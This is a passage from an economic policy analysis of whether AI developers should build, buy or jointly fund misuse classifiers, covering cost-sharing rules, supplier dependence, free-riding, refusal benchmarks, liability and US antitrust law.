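A small developer should buy a classifier if a product on the market covers the harms it is worried about. If none does, pooling costs about a third less than building. A developer that spends $5 billion a year should build its own classifier and pool only the data and tests. Buying would match the cost of that approach only with a large discount, since even Model Armor would have to cost 37% less than its list price.

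Developers can also mix the options. One could buy a general filter for harassment, pool examples for biological weapons and build its own probe.

### Dependence on a supplier

The formula for buying leaves out the costs of relying on another company. Economists have studied the choice between building and buying since Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), which argued that companies do many things themselves rather than buying them because using the market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts.

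*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes when transaction costs become large enough for a company to do the work itself. Buying works well for generic products because the customer and the supplier can each easily find another partner. Producing in-house becomes the better option as the two invest in things that have little value outside their relationship, which makes them depend on each other. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the supplier may not act in the customer's interest when something important and unexpected comes up.

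A filter for insults is close to generic. Several companies sell one and compete on price, and a customer can switch after some testing. A biology classifier tuned to one developer's model and users is much more specific. Its supplier might need access to the model's activations and to examples of real traffic, and a replacement could take months to build. The developer and supplier also can't list next year's jailbreaks in a contract, or agree in advance how many engineers the supplier must assign to each. Williamson's theory therefore suggests buying the insult filter and building the biology classifier in-house.

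Pooling falls between building and buying. Members depend on each other, but they can agree at the start that everyone keeps a copy of the data and the classifier if the arrangement ends.

The formula can include the cost of dependence as D, the total expected loss from relying on the supplier over the classifier's life. Building is then cheaper when q exceeds (F − D) ÷ (p − c). If D is $10 million, the break-even volume at AWS's standard price halves from 36 billion exchanges to 18 billion. D could be negative for a developer whose own classifier would be unreliable.

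### When a service ends

Perspective API shows that a widely used classifier can be shut down. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered this toxicity classifier free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, for users that included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the API's last day. Jigsaw says it is closing the API because demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and it is not offering users direct help with moving to another one.

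The retirement of Azure Content Moderator is easier on its customers. Microsoft deprecated the service in February 2024, will retire it in March 2027, and offers a newer product in its place. Three years is enough time for customers to test a replacement or build one.

The expected cost of a supplier withdrawing a generic filter is small. If there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier ends the service, and switching costs $3 million, the expected cost is $300,000 a year. If no other supplier exists and the developer would have to build a replacement for $20 million, the expected cost is $2 million a year. A period without protection could cost far more than either.

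### Updates the customer doesn't control

A supplier can also change a classifier without withdrawing it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective periodically and didn't let users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of the model. The label changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 prompts and the other way for 232, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A company that blocked everything labelled toxic would have blocked about half as many of those prompts after the update.

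Suppliers handle updates differently. AWS updates its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them. OpenAI lets customers of its moderation model stay on a fixed version, which keeps results stable, but the only one it lists is from September 2024. Stability is useful for filtering insults, but a two-year-old classifier would be badly out of date against people who keep inventing jailbreaks.

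Slow updates leave a developer exposed to new jailbreaks for longer, even if each update is good. Suppose a developer's own team could fix a new jailbreak in 5 days, while a supplier with many customers takes 20. With six serious jailbreaks a year, relying on the supplier would add 90 days of exposure. But a supplier might be faster than an inexperienced team, and it would hear about attacks on its other customers. A developer should ask for a guaranteed repair time before it signs a contract, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

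### Loss of in-house skill

Staff who build a classifier learn much more about how it fails than customers of a closed service do. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and found that researchers could measure its biases but could not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented enough about the training data and the people who labelled it. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which the published documentation didn't mention. A company that relied on it to check long answers would have left most of each answer unchecked, possibly without knowing.

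In-house skill is also hard to rebuild once lost. A developer that has bought its classifiers for three years may have nobody who can judge a rival product or build a replacement when the supplier raises its prices. The simplest protection is to keep a few staff who write their own tests and regularly attack the bought system. At $800,000 each, three staff would cost $2.4 million a year, more than the $1 million the smallest developer in the comparison would pay for Model Armor.

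### Exposure of user data

A developer that uses a hosted classifier with its own model has to send users' conversations to the classifier's supplier. Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell AI models as well as classification, so the supplier may be a direct competitor. The conversations could reveal what customers use the product for, and a breach at the supplier would expose their contents.

This is less of a problem for a company that builds its product on someone else's model. OpenAI, for example, can return moderation scores in the same response as the generated text. The customer has already sent OpenAI the conversation, so the moderation check exposes nothing more.

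With a shared second stage, a developer using a probe like Anthropic's would send out only around 5.5% of its exchanges. But those would be the ones that look most suspicious, and many of them will come from scientists working on unpublished research. For a classifier against weapons misuse, it would be safer for each member to run its own copy, as long as every member can keep that copy secure.

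## How can rivals divide the cost, and why might some not pay?

The pooling examples so far split the fixed cost equally, which is reasonable if every member needs the same classifier. But a company with a general chatbot may need only a basic classifier, while one that sells a frontier model to laboratories needs a much better one. They have to agree on a split that leaves each company better off than if it built a classifier alone.

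### Three ways to split the bill

Suppose developer A needs a classifier that costs $6 million to build, B needs one that costs $12 million, and C needs one that costs $18 million. Each classifier includes everything in the cheaper ones, so the three developers can pool their money and build only C's, for $18 million. Economists call this an airport problem, because a runway long enough for the largest plane also serves the smaller ones.

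| | Cost of building alone | Equal shares | Shares by traffic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50% of traffic) | $6 million | $6 million | $9 million | $2 million |
| B (30% of traffic) | $12 million | $6 million | $5.4 million | $5 million |
| C (20% of traffic) | $18 million | $6 million | $3.6 million | $11 million |

With equal shares, A saves nothing. If C needed a $21 million classifier instead, each share would be $7 million and A would leave.

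Splitting the cost by traffic is even worse for A, which has the most users and the simplest needs. A would pay $9 million for something it could build for $6 million. It makes sense to divide the running cost of a joint service by traffic, but not the fixed cost, so a pool can charge for the two separately.

Under the Shapley value, each developer pays the average amount it adds to the total cost, taken over every order in which the developers could join. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

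| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Ten developers could join in more than 3.6 million orders, so calculating shares for a larger pool needs a shortcut. Littlechild and Owen's *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) gives one for cases where serving a group costs the same as serving its largest member. If serving A, B and C separately would cost $6 million, $12 million and $18 million, all three split the first $6 million, B and C split the next $6 million, and C pays the last $6 million alone. A therefore pays $2 million, B pays $5 million (2 + 3), and C pays $11 million (2 + 3 + 6). The same rule had already been proposed for airport landing charges.

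### Why nobody would do better alone

*Airport Problems* (2014) requires that everyone pay something and that nobody pay more than they would alone. The Shapley split meets both conditions, and it saves A $4 million and B and C $7 million each.

No pair would do better by leaving together either. A and B pay $7 million together, but building B's classifier on their own would cost them $12 million. A and C pay $13 million, and B and C pay $16 million, but either pair would need $18 million to build C's classifier alone. The same is true of any number of developers, because a group pays nothing for a step that none of its members needs, and at most the full price of a step that any of them needs. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023), which applies the rule to electricity markets, states formally that the Shapley value of an airport problem lies in the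 "core", the set of splits that no group can improve on by leaving.

Equal shares are also in the core here, though only just, so stability isn't a decisive argument for the Shapley value. The other argument is fairness. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* lists natural properties that a split of runway costs should have and proves that only the Shapley value has all of them.

The costs of joining can still keep a developer out. If adaptation and coordination cost each developer $5 million, as in the earlier pooling example, A would spend $5 million to save $4 million, so it should stay out. B would then pay $6 million and C $12 million, and each would be only $1 million better off than alone.

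The shortcut also assumes that each classifier includes the cheaper ones. If A needs protection against chemical weapons and B against cyberattacks, neither classifier includes the other. The pool could treat each kind of harm as a separate airport problem and charge only the developers that need protection against it.

A developer might also lie about its needs. If B claims to need only the $6 million version, its bill falls from $5 million to $2 million and C's rises from $11 million to $14 million. B gains from this only if it gets the better version anyway. To prevent this, the pool must be able to limit each member to the version it paid for, which is impossible once somebody publishes the finished classifier.

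### Free-riding on a published classifier

If C is going to build and publish its classifier, A and B should wait for it instead of joining a pool. A would save $2 million and B would save $5 million, while C would pay $18 million instead of $11 million. C may still go ahead if the classifier is worth that much to it. But if C expects somebody else to publish one, it may also wait, leaving nobody with a classifier.

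Free-riding can also prevent improvements that everyone wants. Suppose a better set of training examples would cost $9 million and be worth $5 million to each of the three developers. The examples would be worth $15 million in total, but no developer would pay $9 million alone for a $5 million benefit. If only paying members can use the examples, each can pay $3 million and be $2 million better off.

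A closed group therefore reduces free-riding as well as keeping the classifier away from attackers. But developers who refuse to pay go without it, and their models may be the ones that most need it.

### The best contributor and the weakest

The severity of free-riding depends on how contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) also described best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, where only the smallest does.

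A published classifier is close to a best-shot good, because every developer can copy the best one and ignore the rest. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse than usual for best-shot goods. The second-best effort is wasted, so everyone except the leading contributor has a reason to do nothing.

Protection against someone who needs help from only one AI service is closer to a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder for such goods. A developer that cuts its own effort lowers everyone's protection, including its own, so it can't rely on the others to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and strongly confirmed them.

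This would be good news if all AI developers cared about misuse to a similar degree. If they don't, the developer that cares least sets the level of protection for everyone. The others might then do best to give it a classifier for free, even though that rewards it for not paying.

### Who supplies protection now?

Protection is currently very uneven. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 398 hazardous biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users, and 144 harmless or borderline prompts that it should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers, then retested four of them in July.

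| Model | Weights | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | Not retested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not retested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not retested |

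These results look very much like a weakest-link problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and someone who tried the best combination of six models would have got answers to only nine more. Developers outside this panel can do better than most of those in it. Reflection AI reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model refused 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about dual-use research.

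The scores count refusals from both the model's training and any separate filter, so they don't measure classifiers alone. They also don't measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone, and the test included no jailbreaks. Several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that no open-weight model in the study refused even half of the hazardous prompts, and that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. It concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That seems right for abilities that open models already have, but when an ability first appears in a closed model, good safeguards could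 still delay its misuse by several months.

A shared classifier can't close most of this gap, even if its owners give it away, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. The developer could use the classifier on its own hosted service. It could also use the pool's training examples to train the model itself to refuse, but people who download the model can train it to stop refusing.

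### The temptation to switch a classifier off

A developer with a free classifier still has to pay to run it. Suppose five firms each pay $100 million a year to run one. Each firm's classifier prevents $200 million of expected harm to the industry, such as lawsuits and lost customers after an attack. Of that, $40 million would have fallen on the firm itself and $40 million on each of the other four.

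| Other firms running a classifier | This firm's net benefit if it runs its own | If it switches its own off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $100 million | $160 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 0 | −$60 million | $0 |

Each firm is $60 million better off with its classifier switched off, whatever the others do. If all five switch theirs off, each ends up with nothing instead of $100 million. Amodei warns of this "prisoner's dilemma", noting that some AI companies have no such classifiers and that nothing requires the others to keep theirs.

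Sharing the fixed cost doesn't give firms a reason to keep the classifier running, because each would still gain $60 million by switching it off, whether it cost $20 million to build or nothing. Lowering the running cost could give them one. If the $100 million running cost corresponds to the nearly 5% of inference costs that Amodei gives for some models, a system that adds 0.8% would cost $16 million. That is less than the $40 million of harm each firm avoids for itself, so each would run the classifier out of self-interest. Publishing a design that is cheaper to run could therefore do more to keep classifiers running than paying for somebody's training data. But the running cost should include business lost to false refusals, which may be the larger part for some firms.

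The example assumes that each classifier prevents $200 million of harm regardless of what the other firms do. If attackers instead move to any unprotected service, the five classifiers might prevent $1 billion of harm together but none if even one is off. A firm whose four rivals all run classifiers would then gain $100 million by running its own and nothing by switching it off. No firm is tempted to defect in that case, but each has to trust all the others to keep their classifiers on. If one refuses, or if an equally capable open-weight model will answer any request, the other firms lose their financial reason to continue.

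*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, large shared gains, large shared losses if everyone defects, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, and little to gain from defecting. In the five-firm example, a cheaper classifier reduces both what a firm loses if others don't reciprocate and what it gains by defecting.

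Firms also have more reason to keep their classifiers on when the others can respond in later years. If one firm switches its classifier off and the other four switch theirs off a year later, the first firm gains $60 million once and then loses $100 million every year. But a responsible company shouldn't carry out a threat to remove protection against weapons. A contract with a penalty above $60 million for switching off a classifier would be better, provided competition law allows it.

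The other firms also have to notice the defection. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Hidden safeguards could cause the same difficulty. SecureBio now retests models regularly, which makes some changes visible. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, because filters outside the model blocked fewer of them. The test can't show why the filters blocked fewer prompts. xAI might have wanted to save money, or to reduce false refusals, since the model also answered slightly more harmless prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the harmless and borderline prompts on November 5, up from 37.3% on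 October 29, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones.

A firm that is losing the race may be the most likely to defect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, and the paper notes earlier evidence that the effect of competition depends on context.

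### Reputation and customers

Reputation gives firms some reason to keep their classifiers on. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one. But few customers can judge the safety of an AI system, just as few airline passengers can judge aviation software. Public test results, such as SecureBio's, help, although a system could do well on simple prompts and still be easy to jailbreak.

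Even well-informed customers may not demand protection against biological weapons, because most victims of an attack would be strangers to them. But they do notice when a chatbot refuses an ordinary chemistry question, so their demands could push a developer to weaken its classifier.

Companies don't act only for profit, and Askell and colleagues treat the assumption that they do as a kind of worst case. Amodei writes that Anthropic accepts lower margins to run its classifiers because it thinks this is right. Such motives explain why some firms still pay for classifiers, but they don't guarantee that rivals will too.

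### Why a supplier may do too little

Customers have a stronger incentive to pay for safety when accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains over fees with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much data to add. The provider's data helps every firm, but fits each one less well than the firm's own data would. If a firm adds k examples and the provider supplies n (counting the model's baseline safety as one), the firm has the equivalent of:

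k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data transfers. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the provider are as useful as 100 of the firm's own.

The provider has already spent its money when the bargaining starts, so it gets only part of the value it creates and may collect too little data. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and the firms still do some safety work themselves. Tsoy's formulas then imply:

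provider's data ÷ best amount for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the provider's share of the gains from each deal. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

In this case the firms make up for the provider's underinvestment, so their products are no less safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the firms instead rely entirely on the provider, its underinvestment can make their products less safe.

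Much of this should apply to a company that sells classifiers to AI developers. It also has to spend most of the money before agreeing on prices, and customers who bargain separately won't offer it the full value of its work. The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing to fund the classifier together before the supplier builds it. In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests more when it charges flat subscriptions than when it charges per token, which is a reason to fund a shared classifier through membership fees.

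Tsoy's more encouraging results apply less well to safety classifiers. In the model, competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because fewer accidents mean lower costs and more sales. A developer gains no such everyday advantage from preventing a rare attack on the public. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents fall smoothly as safety data grows, whereas attackers adapt to a classifier. For biological weapons, underinvestment is probably worse than in the model, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the market.

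Tsoy finds that firms using an open-weight model generally end up with less total safety investment, because they lose the benefit of a provider's continuing work.

### Liability and insurance

Liability could give a firm a direct financial reason to pay for a classifier. If the firm had to pay for all $200 million of the harm that a classifier would have prevented, it would spend $100 million on one. But a victim would have to prove that a particular model helped the attacker, and damages from a major attack could exceed everything the firm owns.

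The total amount of liability matters more than how it is split. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider raises the provider's fees but leaves investment unchanged. Similarly, a developer that makes its classifier supplier liable for missed attacks should expect a higher price, but not necessarily a better classifier. New liability does increase investment if more safety work can prevent the accidents.

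*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes free-riding among AI firms and considers making the whole industry liable for whatever losses remain after a catastrophe. This alone wouldn't remove the temptation in the five-firm example, because each firm would still pay only a fifth of the $200 million. The paper also considers mandatory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's central regulator. An insurer could refuse cover to any firm that switches its classifier off, or charge it at least $60 million more. Liability will do little to influence any developer that sincerely believes its models are safe, but an insurer's conditions would still apply to it.

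### Legal requirements

A legal requirement can also bind firms that would never join a pool. In the five-firm example, a penalty above $60 million is enough to deter a firm from switching its classifier off if inspectors always catch violators. If they catch one in four, the penalty has to exceed $240 million.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards don't cause the provider or the firms to cut their total investment, but very strict ones can make the provider leave the market. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the government has to pay for them. A subsidy for a classifier would have to cover running costs to solve the switching-off problem, since a one-off grant to build it wouldn't be enough.

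If a law required only "a classifier", a firm could comply with one whose threshold was so high that it blocked almost nothing. The law could instead require a minimum result on a common test, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that regulators use standard benchmarks to compare models. They also warn that a uniform approach can create shared blind spots. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme among the hazardous prompts.

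Amodei expects voluntary standards and outside evaluations to help but thinks government action may be necessary. He would begin with transparency rules and add narrower requirements as the evidence improves, and he thinks it may soon be time for such requirements on biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices law. A national law would leave foreign developers free to offer unprotected models and could do little about weights already public.

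### Can cheaper safety lead to riskier releases?

Even if every firm keeps its classifier on, cheaper classifiers could lead developers to release models they would otherwise withhold. Suppose a developer would earn $200 million from releasing a model but expects misuse to cost it $300 million, so it doesn't release. A shared classifier that halves the expected cost to $150 million makes the release profitable. Releasing the model then raises its expected misuse cost from zero to $150 million. If a second developer would have released a similar model unprotected, the classifier cuts that developer's expected cost from $300 million to $150 million. The two developers' combined expected cost is $300 million with or without the classifier.

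*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a formal model in which safer technology can lead rival states to deploy it in riskier ways. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which companies trade safety against performance. In that model, deployed systems can be just as risky after a safety breakthrough as before, because companies use the improvement to take more risk elsewhere.

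Classifiers do affect releases. Several leading developers cited safeguards to justify releases in 2025, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier instead of waiting for a better one. But neither case shows that the extra releases cancelled out the protection. Whether they did depends on how many developers would have held back without a classifier and how effective the classifier is. If the classifier in the example prevented 90% of the misuse, the total expected cost would fall from $300 million to $60 million, even with both models on the market. This sum leaves out the extra model's benefits.

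*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies the related question of what happens when AI developers' inputs become cheaper. In its model, safety can rise or fall, depending on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can reduce it. A pool that gives its classifier to a careless developer should therefore attach conditions, such as keeping the classifier switched on and letting outsiders test it.

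## What have developers pooled so far, and what does competition law allow?

As of early December 2026, no two frontier developers appear to run a production classifier together. They share some of the materials used to build classifiers, under arrangements that differ mainly in who pays.

| Arrangement | What developers share | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ROOST, a non-profit | Free guard models, written policies and software | Technology companies and donors |
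| SecureBio, a specialist supplier | Tests, training data and lists of dangerous topics | Developers that buy them, donors and governments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about threats, and research grants | Member companies, with donors adding to the grants |
| Nuclear classifier | Government knowledge of what to look for | The US government and Anthropic |

### Free tools from companies and donors

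ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, launched in February 2025 with about $27 million for its first four years. The money came from donors and technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. That is less than $7 million a year for everything ROOST does, compared with $8 million a year to maintain one frontier classifier in the earlier illustration. ROOST can't afford to build such a classifier, so it depends on companies to donate what they have already built.

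OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard was one such donation. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes months of joint technical work before the release. OpenAI supplied the model, and ROOST tested it and set up a community for people who use open models to moderate content. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and ROOST promises that nobody can ever withdraw it. Its users therefore can't lose access the way Perspective's users are about to. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep the model up to date.

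ROOST's community also shares written policies. In March 2026, OpenAI published teen safety policies there on six topics, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them, and everyone.ai then wrote its own policy on excessive reliance on chatbots. None of OpenAI's six policies deals with weapons. Companies can publish rules about dangerous challenges at little risk, but a detailed list of what a biology classifier flags would also help people trying to evade it.

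### Specialist suppliers

SecureBio supplies material for making models safer as well as testing them. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that it delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that were used in designing several frontier models. Developers use such lists to filter dangerous material out of training data. This safeguard differs from a classifier that checks requests, but similar lists could help define what a classifier should block.

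SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several frontier developers. Each can sign its own contract without negotiating with its rivals, and together they share the cost of writing the questions. This is close to pooling data and tests, the option that looked best for large developers in the earlier cost comparison.

Developers cover only part of the cost. SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum. It also has a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of a contract with the EU's AI Office. Without this support, SecureBio might have to charge much more or do less.

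A supplier that provides both training material and tests has to keep the two separate, or a model could do well because it has seen similar questions. Developers that rely on the same supplier's list also run some risk that their classifiers will fail in the same way.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Publications* page records an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and a progress update in February 2026. The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one member has led another to fix its classifier.

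The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with over $10 million from four AI companies and several donors. The fund pays for independent research, including work on biological risk, and announced new grants in December 2025. Rivals have therefore pooled money directly, but the starting sum is only about half the illustrative cost of building one classifier.

Forum members avoid some subjects even among themselves. US developers accuse Chinese ones of "distillation", which here means training a model on a rival's outputs without permission. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. The Forum also leaves out SpaceXAI and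 every smaller developer, including those that would gain most from sharing a classifier.

### The nuclear classifier

Private companies find it particularly hard to write rules about nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about topics like nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on artificial conversations and began using it on Claude's traffic.

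Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. This doesn't tell us much about how it would perform on live traffic, where nearly all nuclear questions are harmless. If one in 10,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged even 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false flags for every dangerous conversation.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The Forum published an update on AI and nuclear security in January 2026. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier, though some may have built their own from similar advice without saying so.

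The expert knowledge is probably the part most worth sharing. The government has already paid for it and could give the same indicators to ten developers for little more than it costs to give them to one. Each developer would still pay to train and run its own classifier.

### Shared tests of safeguards

Developers still have no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard works. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, including that developers report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each type of biological risk and for harmless prompts wrongly blocked. It also recommends that they report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards.

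The GovAI report recommends publishing separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that developers state how their safeguards will get stronger as models become more capable, and that they give vetted scientists broader access. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into one rating. This part is preliminary because current tests mostly cover the model, not other protections such as access controls and monitoring after release.

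Common tests would be useful even if developers never shared a classifier. A small company could use them to compare classifiers before buying one, and members of a pool could use them to check whether their shared classifier was improving.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

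### How DNA companies share screening tools

Companies that make DNA to order have been sharing safety tools for longer than AI developers have. Customers send them genetic sequences, and many of the companies compare each order with known threats and check who the customer is, to avoid supplying part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Like AI developers, they are looking for very rare misuse among many legitimate requests.

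Competing companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium's members estimate that they have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. At first each company paid for its own screening. This burdened small firms and gave a cost advantage to companies that didn't screen.

Two non-profits now offer free screening tools. The Common Mechanism, from the Geneva-based organisation IBBIS, is open-source software that a company runs on its own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a screening service. Donors pay for most of the development, which spares companies much of the fixed cost. Companies still pay to connect the tools to their ordering systems and to have experts investigate flagged orders.

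*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which cuts each DNA order into short fragments, encrypts them and looks for matches in an encrypted database of threats. The encryption hides the order, which may be a trade secret, from SecureDNA and hides the list of threats from the company making the DNA. The paper reports results on 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China, so companies in rival countries were willing to use the same tool.

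AI developers would like the same two kinds of secrecy but would find them harder to achieve. SecureDNA looks for matching fragments, which is fairly simple to do on encrypted data. A safety classifier has to interpret language, and running a large language model on encrypted text still takes far too much computation for ordinary traffic.

The free tools can also share a weakness. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar while their structure stayed similar. Several screening tools missed many of the redesigned sequences. The researchers told the tools' makers privately and worked with them on fixes before publishing. The improved tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. A small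 group of suppliers could therefore improve protection at many companies at once.

The biggest limit is that a company can choose not to screen. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. A customer refused by one company can try another, just as someone can try several chatbots.

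DNA companies also decide for themselves whether to fill an order that a shared tool flags. This arrangement suits competition law too, because the companies share tools for finding dangerous orders without having to agree on which customers to turn away.

### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to build a shared classifier should usually fall under the more lenient rule of reason, because it lets companies build the classifier more cheaply and leaves them free to compete on everything else.

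The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

This act suits companies that jointly pay $20 million for a classifier much better than it suits researchers sharing urgent findings, because the companies will sign a contract anyway. Just Security argues that the act rarely helps with AI security because the work moves too fast for formal contracts, which is a fair point about two researchers who want to discuss a new jailbreak the same day. The act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, or exchanges of price and cost information that the project doesn't need.

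Setting standards together is also generally lawful, as long as companies don't use the standard to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel pipe makers immunity from antitrust law. Companies that make closed models could face a similar claim if, without a good technical reason, they wrote a safety standard that open-weight models couldn't meet.

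Joint purchasing can lower costs, but it can also give buyers too much power over a supplier. US agencies once had a guideline for hospitals that treated joint purchasing as safe if the group bought less than 35% of the product sold on the market and the product cost each member less than 20% of its revenue. The agencies withdrew the guideline in 2023, but it is still a rough guide to when joint purchasing raises concern. A classifier would cost a leading AI developer far less than 20% of its revenue. The 35% limit would be harder to meet, because four frontier developers might buy most of the specialist biosecurity data sold. If they bargained as one buyer, they could push the price so low that the supplier invested less.

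Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed project, but Just Security reports that this often takes months. That wait would be tolerable for a classifier that takes a year to build, but too long for sharing an urgent warning.

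### When would a classifier project break the law?

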